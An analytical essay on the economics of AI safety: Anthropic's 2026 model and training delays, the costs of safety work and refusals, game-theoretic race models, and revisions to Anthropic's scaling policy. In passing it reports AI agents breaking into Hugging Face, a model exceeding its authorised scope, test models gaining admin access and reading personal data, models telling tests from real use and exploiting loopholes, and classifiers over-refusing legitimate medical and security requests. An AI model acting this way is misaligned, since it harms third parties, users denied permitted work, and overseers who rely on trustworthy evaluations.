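Anthropic's longest delay in 2026 involved Mythos, a model that is unusually good at hacking. The company had trained a model of this class by February but gave only a few partners access, to strengthen their defences, before opening it to the public in June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Richard Whaling, a researcher at a security start-up quoted in Fortune (2026), had another explanation: Anthropic probably lacked the chips to serve such a large model at scale. If he was right, part of the delay cost nothing, because Anthropic couldn't have sold much of the model anyway.

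Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next base model. In its October prospectus, the company said the delay would last more than a month and was meant to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. On 30 November Amodei said the delay would last six weeks or more, from November to January, and gave better alignment (training a model to act as people intend) as another reason. Anthropic has also paused the general release of some new models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one frontier model during further testing, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

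If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every T months, and one of two equal developers pauses for d months, the rival's model will then be able to complete tasks 2^(d/T) times as long as the paused developer's model can.

| Delay | Rival's lead if task length doubles every 4 months | Rival's lead if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 19% | 41% |
| 6 weeks | 30% | 68% |
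| 3 months | 68% | 183% |
| 4 months | 100% | 300% |

If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, a firm that waits one month can offer a model that handles a 16-hour task when its rival's handles a 19-hour one. If both then improve at the same rate, the rival stays 19% ahead. This is the fixed handicap from the earlier growth example. Many customers wouldn't notice it because their tasks take minutes.

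The right-hand column matters because development is speeding up. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR estimated that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If the pace doubled again, a six-week delay would set a developer back as much as a three-month delay does now. A firm that postpones a model also postpones the model's help with its research, so the rival's lead could grow.

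Anthropic is deliberately giving up a little of that help. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research that makes later models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it immediately.

The loss in sales is harder to estimate. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Customers move to new models quickly, but most would probably have kept buying the old ones for a while, so a delay costs the extra sales the new model would have brought. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $6.75 billion a month at the end of October. If the next model would have raised that by 10%, launching it six weeks late would lose about $1 billion, plus the sales to any customers who leave for good.

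The pause may delay Anthropic by less than six weeks. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research runs have continued and that Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another commenter thought OpenAI had slowed by about as much in the autumn. If so, Anthropic lost little ground to its main rival.

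### Computing power and staff

Anthropic said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week of July 2026, according to Wang and Soni of Reuters. The prospectus they reviewed gave no total for safety spending. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing power for research, training and internal use in the first half of the year. A 6% share of that would put safety spending at roughly $350 million, or 2% of revenue.

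That figure could be much too high or too low, because it covers a single week and Anthropic decided what counted as safety work. As a share of research computing, it also leaves out the computing power that classifiers use to check customers' requests.

Raising the share would slow a developer somewhat. If Anthropic doubled it to 12%, other research would have about 6% less computing power. If progress slowed in proportion, the company would lose about three weeks a year, half the time lost to the pretraining delay. The loss would probably be smaller, because doubling a research team's chips rarely doubles its results.

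People may be scarcer than chips. Dozens of Anthropic engineers who had worked on making models more capable have moved to safety, security and monitoring teams, and more than 100 other employees are following, UA.News reports. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the move affects at least 2% of them and probably a larger share of its researchers. Some of their new work also protects Anthropic's business, because a thief who copied the model weights would have the product.

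### Customers refused and requests blocked

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Revenue for the period was $33.2 billion, so these customers paid about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, several times the rough figure for safety computing. Anthropic keeps earning from them while it investigates, which gives it a financial reason to investigate slowly. It expects their share of revenue to fall as enforcement improves.

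That range overstates the cost of refusing dangerous business, because commercial terms also forbid many things that have little to do with safety. Blocking a customer also frees computing power, and Anthropic could resell much of it in 2026 because it had more demand than it could serve. Turning customers away therefore costs a firm much less when it is short of chips than when it has chips to spare.

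*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also turns away companies controlled from China. The amount of lost sales is unknown. The policy may offset part of that loss, because a company that can't buy Claude will find it harder to train a rival model on Claude's answers.

Refusing individual requests annoys far more customers than refusing to serve whole companies does. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will block about 100 harmless requests for every dangerous one, so almost everyone it interrupts is a legitimate customer.

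Buyers complained that Anthropic's first Fable and Mythos releases refused legitimate requests. In September Anthropic issued updated versions and promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such a drop could come from better classifiers or more lenient ones, and an outsider can't tell which from the number of interventions alone. At about the same time, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model might slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

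### Political exposure

Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its models. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that the Defense Department then labelled the company a national security risk and barred it as a supplier. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by the newsletter writer itbb, calls the consequences "a real and continuing price", though it is unclear how much Anthropic lost in contracts.

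Anthropic's total sales reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter, up from $787 million a year earlier, though they might have grown faster without the ban. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which were buying Claude mainly for coding. Downloads of Claude's app also reportedly rose after the dispute, but free downloads bring in no money by themselves, and the rise may reflect days of news coverage more than public support for Anthropic's stance.

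On 12 June a government order to block foreign users led Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models, including Claude Fable 5. The company did not choose this interruption, so it isn't a cost of safety in the usual sense. But Anthropic's candour may have contributed to the order, since it had been telling the public since April how dangerous Mythos was, and a government is more likely to restrict a model whose own maker describes it that way.

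Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the following quarter, from about 145% to 45%. At the second quarter's growth rate, sales would have reached about $28 billion instead of $17 billion. The suspension is only one of several possible reasons for the $11 billion gap. Besides the unpopular Claude models and the slow summer season mentioned earlier, thezvi points to Fable's data retention terms and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Growth of 145% a quarter could not have lasted long anyway. Because all these explanations apply to the same quarter at one company, their effects can't be separated using the sales figures.

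### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September Reuters relayed a report that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

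Shelving GPT-6.1 may have cost OpenAI sales, which stalled in the autumn weeks when the model would have been available. OpenAI's price cuts, the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5 in September could also explain the stall. Outsiders also can't tell whether the work that made 6.2 fit to release made it less appealing.

The shelving may not count as a cost of safety. An agent that exceeds its authority could delete a customer's files or email the wrong people, so even a company with no interest in public safety would have reason to hold it back.

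### What buyers can see for themselves

Amodei has argued that companies want models they can easily control and understand, so safety work and sales go together, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). That doesn't show they chose Claude for its safety, since the same companies would buy the best coding model from anyone.

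The argument that customers reward safety is strongest for reliability, because they can test it. An engineering team learns within days whether an agent follows instructions, and it can leave if the agent doesn't. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the Tech Trenches blogger says he went back to Opus 4.5 after finding that Opus 4.6 had stopped following instructions within weeks. Anthropic's reputation for caution did not make up for that failure.

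Hospitals and banks have more reason than most buyers to pay for a careful supplier, since they answer to regulators for their mistakes. Boston 25 News describes Anthropic as courting business customers by emphasising safety, but there is no measure of how much more these customers pay. Safeguards may also hinder regulated customers most, since a hospital, for example, asks the medical and biology questions that Anthropic's classifiers kept interrupting.

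Caution also helps with recruiting, which matters when researchers are scarce. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". This may make the whole industry more careful, but Anthropic loses the hiring advantage once rivals copy the practice. Staff who join for safety may also leave over it, as an Anthropic researcher did in 2026 while warning that AI could escape human control.

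Safety work also saves a developer the cost of accidents. NDTV reports that four Anthropic models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one of them gained administrator access and read someone's personal data. Anthropic had to notify those affected and suspend some of its testing. A worse accident could bring lawsuits, and Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic one, according to CBS News. Fear of liability restrains a small developer less than a company worth more than $1 trillion, because a small developer that causes the same disaster can lose only what it has.

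### Protecting strangers

Buyers have little reason to pay for precautions that protect other people. A car buyer will pay for better brakes but gains almost nothing personally from a cleaner exhaust.

Suppose a filter against misuse costs each of a developer's 12,000 large customers $1,000 a year in wrongly blocked requests, and prevents $50 million a year of harm to the public. The filter costs customers $12 million a year in total, so it is well worth having. But each customer gets only a tiny share of the benefit, and can save its $1,000 by moving to a rival without the filter. If every customer does so, the developer loses their business and the filter no longer protects the public.

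A customer who cares about strangers has another reason to hesitate, because an attacker blocked by one developer may use another's model, and then paying for the filter protects nobody. Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos was unusual because it could help people outside the company even if rivals caught up later. Amodei says the delay gave many companies time to prepare before AI with strong hacking abilities became widely available. Most of the companies that benefited paid Anthropic nothing for it.

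A government could buy this kind of protection on the public's behalf. But in the best-known government purchasing decision of 2026, the Pentagon dropped a supplier for keeping its restrictions.

### Why unverifiable safety sells badly

Even buyers who would pay for safety must be able to recognise it. The economist George Akerlof explained this problem in 1970 in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers offer an average price and owners of good cars refuse to sell.

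In a hypothetical AI market, a careful developer's service costs $10 to supply and is worth $12 to a buyer who is sure of its quality. A careless developer's service costs $5 to supply and is worth $6. If half the developers are careful and buyers can't tell which, buyers will pay at most $9, the average value. Careful developers lose $1 on each sale, so they leave the market or drop their precautions, and buyers end up with the service worth $6. Careful developers can cover their costs only if they make up at least two-thirds of the market.

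Unlike the sellers in Akerlof's model, AI developers may not know the quality of what they are selling. Anthropic told investors that its models' possible awareness of being tested places "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. AI buyers can also learn from repeated use, which used-car buyers can't, so Akerlof's argument applies poorly to everyday reliability. It applies well to rare disasters, because a customer could use a model safely for years and still not know whether it would help someone build a weapon.

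The pretraining delay is a precaution that outsiders can't check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic decides when the security work is good enough to resume. The blogger accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic has also brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with much the same access as employees. These inspectors can help solve Akerlof's problem, but only as far as they can publish what they find. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

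The Pentagon publicly confirmed its dispute with Anthropic, so no inspector was needed to verify it. A developer that wants credit for its caution may therefore do better with a public refusal than with a private delay that costs more. This could push firms towards precautions that look good, even when others would reduce risk more.

### Whether the market will pay

Anthropic says in its prospectus that building reliable and secure AI is a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it". It also says that the returns on its safety investments are unclear, and that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". Companies selling shares have to disclose risks and want to sound optimistic, so some tension between such statements is normal. The statements are compatible if the market rewards reliability but not other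 precautions, which would then depend on the firm's conscience.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that developers have a powerful incentive to correct their models' behaviour, according to the French technology site Clubic. He says consumers will never buy a dangerous product, so a developer that ignores this will fall behind. He distinguishes between giving up on building better cars and declining to sell faster ones until they are safe.

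His argument holds for dangers to the buyer, but OpenAI's experience in 2026 counts against it for dangers to others. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, yet OpenAI's sales surged when it launched GPT-6 in September. Any customers who left over the break-in were too few to stop the surge.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. The rise is weak evidence that investors value safety, because index funds had to buy the shares that day as MSCI added them to its global indexes, and most of the news was old. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus in October, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported on the day trading began. The rise is slightly better evidence that investors did not expect six weeks to cost Anthropic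 much.

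## Do more competitors make AI developers less careful?

Buyers rarely pay for precautions that protect strangers, so a developer that takes them bears most of the cost itself. How much cost it will accept depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. In several formal models of this choice, developers take less care when they have more rivals, but the models' assumptions fit some parts of the AI market better than others.

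### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that later ones often start from, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The larger μ is, the more winning depends on talent and resources rather than on skipping precautions.

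A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and its AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". When e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then face the same choice, so they pick the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find the equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone, consider a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε.

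- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth e more than a rival's win if the AI succeeds, which happens with probability s, so the team gains εse/μ.
- It would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. This costs it ε/n.

The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ/(ne)

with a ceiling of 1. If μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. The reward for cutting corners, ε/μ, is the same however many teams take part. But a team in a crowded race will probably lose, so it gives up little by making its own win more dangerous. If e falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety.

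Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for better-informed teams. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level s = x/(ne − e + 1), capped at 1. More capable teams are therefore more careful, and the most capable one always wins.

If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). These payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, so the leader can be that careful without giving its rival a reason to overtake. When μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

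| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk in every row, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

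Developers today know roughly how capable their rivals' released models are, so the bottom row is probably the closest to the AI market. In that row, how careful the leader is depends on how far ahead it is. Recent technical leads have typically lasted only weeks, which would leave the leader little room for caution.

### When one team refuses to cut corners

In these equilibria, every team adjusts its safety to the competition, but a safety-oriented firm might keep its safety at 1 whatever its rivals do. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider such a firm, but we can work out what would happen to it from their assumptions.

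Suppose two teams know neither team's capabilities, with μ = 1 and e = 1. If the careful team keeps its choice secret, its rival stays at a safety level of 0.5 and the careful team wins only one race in eight. If the careful team credibly commits in public, the rival's best safety level rises to about 0.82, and the careful team wins a third of the time. The chance of disaster is then 12%, compared with 50% if neither team commits. Both teams are also better off than if neither had committed, because the rival no longer has to take large risks to win.

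With five teams, the same public commitment raises the other four teams' safety only from 0.20 to 0.25, because they still have one another to beat. The careful team wins about one race in 5,000. Complete safety is an extreme choice, and a firm that gave up less speed would have better odds. Still, the example suggests that restraint works much better against one rival than against several.

### How lock-in raises the stakes

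Enmity (e) can describe a market as well as feelings. If the losing firm keeps half of what the winner earns, e is 0.5. If it keeps almost nothing, e is close to 1. Tipping widens the gap between winning and losing, so it should make firms less careful, as a higher e does. This is an inference, since Armstrong and colleagues did not model market shares. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) supports it by noting that firms may prefer a rival's win to a disaster if the first-mover advantage isn't especially strong. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models a race between two countries in which a safe loser receives 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage.

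In the earlier example of a late release, a strong network effect left the late firm with 7% of the market and its rival with 93%. If profits follow market share, e is about 0.92, and two firms with μ = 1 would choose a safety level of 0.54. With a weak network effect, both firms returned to 50%, so e would be close to 0 and both would choose complete safety.

The formula multiplies the number of firms by the size of the stakes. With μ = 1, two firms choose complete safety if the loser gets at least half as much as the winner, while five firms do so only if each loser gets at least 80% as much. Breaking up a market would therefore help only if it reduced the stakes by a larger factor than it increased the number of firms.

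### Why firms might race towards something they fear

In the newer model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. If the industry's total resources stay the same, splitting them among more firms makes development faster and more dangerous.

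Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Suppose, for example, that two firms are competing, a catastrophe would cost each of them $20 billion, and the chance of one is 40% whoever wins. The winner gains $10 billion if there is no catastrophe. Even a firm certain to win expects to lose $2 billion. If it stays out while its rival builds AGI, it expects to lose $8 billion. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects to lose only $5 billion, so it joins, although both firms would be better off if neither raced.

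*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter racing, because a firm faces the same loss whether or not it races. In the example, joining is still $3 billion better than staying out even if a catastrophe costs $200 billion. But this holds only if joining doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. If the firm's entry raised the chance from 40% to 42%, joining would be about $1 billion worse. Shared danger can deter a firm that thinks its own speed adds to the risk, but a firm that expects its rivals to build the same thing anyway has little reason to hold back.

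In the Chicago model, giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make development safer. Dziuda explains in University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that supporting a limited number of firms gives them "room to pursue both safety and new capability". A firm with few rivals still expects to gain from AGI, and it can protect that gain by spending part of the extra money on safety. If it has many rivals, it may spend more of the money on staying ahead. This would favour a small number of well-funded developers, although the model covers only the danger from the race, not the higher prices and political power that such firms might have.

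The same article reports that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to develop more slowly and safely, because its competitors should then slow down too.

### How much does an extra rival add?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how the number of competitors affects how careful AI developers are. Its model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its model more capable, while the share for safety research stays at 5%. Faster research lets a lab reach a prize sooner but leaves less time to learn how to control the technology. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's future profits.

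Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. A common rule that slows all labs equally is worthwhile if the reduction in risk is at least r, the monthly cost of waiting for future profits. A lab acting alone requires a reduction of at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. The first term is N times larger than r because a catastrophe would hurt all N labs, while each counts only its own loss. The second term is the prize a lab might take from its N − 1 rivals. With three labs, the common rule requires a reduction of 0.25% a month and a lab acting alone requires 8.3%. The prize accounts for 7.5 points of that.

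| Labs and rules | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, head start half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

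These results are less precise than they look because of the starting figures. Gan took the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three racing labs would use half their computing power for research. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. The model also leaves out revenue that labs earn during the race, which gives real developers a reason to serve customers and spend less on research.

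Comparing the rows is more useful. Halving the effect of a head start reduces the risk slightly more than removing one of the three labs. In the main case, a lab a year ahead of a rival has about 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the prize. Halving κ lowers that to about 1.6 times. Making it easier for customers to switch to a later model, for example through portable memory or common standards for connecting tools, should lower κ. In Gan's calculation, that could make development safer without changing the number of developers.

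The effect of extra labs also depends on how they add to the total danger. Gan assumes in his main case that the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own fixed danger, labs may slow down as more of them join, because the prize gives them the strongest incentive to speed up when there are three. Total risk still rises in all the cases he calculated, from one lab to five, because there are more places for something to go wrong.

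Forcing labs to do more safety work helps less when they are racing. If each lab has to use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, racing labs also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, using computing power that had served customers. The risk falls from 75% to about 54%, but with the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would fall to about 4%.

When one lab holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up. If one of three labs slows to the common-rule pace, the other two reduce their research from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the industry achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. For smaller acts of restraint, Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each surviving lab keeps anyway, where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is worth less. This threshold is zero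 with two labs, so the rival always slows down, but it rises to 3 with three labs, 8 with four, and 15 with five. The Chicago finding that rivals should follow a credible commitment therefore seems most reliable for a market with two or three leading developers, and the example of the careful team supports this.

### Rivals that meet every day

Real developers sell their models every month and can change course when they see a rival speed up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such firms. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the top speed at which the firms can advance capability. If the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

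Each firm can race at full speed or pace itself, advancing only as fast as safety knowledge. Profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) if both firms race than if both pace. When the risk λ from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), no agreement to pace can last, because each firm does better by racing whatever the other does. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − g)α. When λ is above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

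Both outcomes are possible when the risk is between the two figures, which are 0.5 and 1 if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. At a risk of 0.9, both firms would earn more if they both paced, but a firm that paces while the other races earns slightly less than if it had raced too. Each firm's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

If β is 1.9, the range runs from 0.05 to 1. Firms that mostly take customers from each other gain little when both race, so they have more reason to agree to a truce, but they can still get stuck racing if they don't trust each other. So two rivals, at least, can compete fiercely for customers while developing more slowly and making safer technology. Fudenberg and Koh do not model three or more firms.

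This problem differs from one in which every firm races whatever its rivals do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield analysed cooperation between AI developers in 2019 without a formal model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits them with the view that competing companies all invest less in safety than they would like, yet end up in much the same relative positions. If so, each firm has a reason to cheat on any agreement to hold back, and only enforcement can sustain one. If Fudenberg and Koh's middle range is the better description, a firm confident that its rival will hold back has no reason to cheat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about countries, also disputes that racing is always the best choice. It argues that the benefits of winning may be overestimated and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

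Trust is harder to build when firms can hide what they are working on. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building an AI model and releasing it, during which rivals can't see it. A firm can then race in secret and have a lasting lead by the time its rival responds. When the threat of a race is what keeps firms pacing, they continue only if the delay is short enough. Independent evaluators inside a company, such as those from METR at Anthropic, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

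That conclusion seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams behave most dangerously when they know more. The difference is whether a firm can react to a rival's cheating. In a single race, a firm that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut corners before it's too late. In a continuing race, a firm that can see its rival's progress can respond to cheating, which makes cheating less profitable. Competition between AI developers resembles the continuing race as long as no single release decides the market.

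Even a firm that allows outside inspection may struggle to prove it is careful. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release tests have become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Rivals can count a firm's chips or try its released models more easily than they can judge how safe those models are. They may therefore find limits on development speed easier to trust than promises about safety.

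### When accidents hurt the firm's own customers

Competition can make AI developers more careful about ordinary failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a model provider that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses money or its reputation. The paper deliberately leaves out catastrophes.

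In this market, companies that use the model invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. As more companies compete, each earns less and has less to spend on safety. But the provider's safety work benefits all of them at once, so it becomes more worthwhile as their number grows. Total safety investment can therefore fall at first and then rise.

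The provider may invest too little in safety training because it pays for the training before it negotiates prices, and each customer then bargains separately over how much of the benefit to pay for. Suppose training costs $10 million and saves ten companies $3 million each. The training is worth doing, but if the provider can recover only a quarter of the savings, it collects $7.5 million and loses money. With 20 such customers, it would collect $15 million and go ahead. The ten companies would be willing to cover the cost together, but they can't arrange this when each negotiates separately.

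In Tsoy's model, total safety investment rises with the provider's bargaining power, the size of the market and the cost of accidents, and falls when safety data are expensive. The provider also invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the token, because per-token fees discourage companies from using the AI model, and safety is more valuable when the AI model is used more.

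Tsoy's main analysis has only one provider, so these results concern competition between the companies that buy a model. They suggest that a developer with many business customers has a commercial reason to make its model reliable, even if the developer isn't liable for accidents. The results don't extend to precautions that protect third parties.

### Where the models agree

The models disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they describe different kinds of competition.

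| Model | What firms compete for | Who bears the harm | Effect of more rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | One win | Every team | Less safety, with one exception |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Reaching AGI first | Every firm, whether or not it races | More risk |
| Gan | One prize, plus a stake that each lab keeps | Every lab | More risk in every case calculated |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Continuing profits | Both firms | Not studied |
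| Tsoy | Sales of ordinary products | The company using the model | More or less safety |

More competitors almost always increase the danger when a disaster would hurt every firm and being first is very valuable. Three models reach this result, but they don't confirm it independently because all three assume a large reward for winning. None of them includes the full harm to the public, and including it would widen the gap between the care firms take and the care society needs.

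A second conclusion, which holds more widely, is that a firm takes less care the more it gains from being ahead, whether the gain comes from a high e, a high κ or a high α. Anthropic's rise among business customers suggests that the rewards for being first in the AI market have so far been smaller and shorter-lived than these models assume. If AI begins to do most of the work of building better AI, an early leader could become much harder to catch, and the more pessimistic models would fit better.

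The number of competitors also depends on which rivals are included. Anthropic and OpenAI receive most of what companies spend on models, but Google, xAI and Meta could still reach a dangerous capability first without many business customers. A developer deciding how long to test can therefore see more competitors than a competition regulator looking at market share would.

Laboratory games can test whether people behave as the models predict. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has people and AI models play companies in a repeated race. In each round, a company that plays safe pays a cost and moves forward one step. A company that doesn't play safe moves one and a half steps but raises its own chance of a setback. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and the leader takes the prize. The AI models tended towards extreme strategies, while people's choices varied more. Formal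 models usually assume that identical firms behave identically, so the variety among people is a reason to doubt that every developer would cut safety to the same level. But the setback falls only on the company that took the risk, so the game can't test whether people would slow down to protect anyone else.

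## Do safety-oriented firms survive by giving up their commitments?

In the race models, one developer's restraint changes its rivals' behaviour mostly when they believe the restraint will last. A developer under pressure can keep its place in the market by dropping its precautions. Anthropic is the best case to study because it published its commitments in 2023 and has dated each revision since.

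### From a promise to pause to a promise with conditions

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. But the policy always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, as an insider who pushed for the 2026 rewrite points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

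Anthropic made its first major revision to the policy in October 2024, after checking how well it had complied. Its version history (Anthropic, 2026) lists small lapses, such as a round of tests that finished three days late. The revised policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter deadline led to rushed tests, which is plausible, but the change also halved how often the company had to check its models.

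A sharper dispute came in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's first model released under ASL-3 protections. The company could not rule out that the model would help novices build biological weapons. In 2023 it had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not done so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, and that these were still missing. About a week before the release, Anthropic had also dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, which it called a minor revision.

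These changes loosened requirements at about the time those requirements would have applied. Still, Anthropic gave Opus 4 the ASL-3 protections without being sure that the model needed them.

The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. Its remaining promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors.

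| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed their precautions | Yes, until it does |
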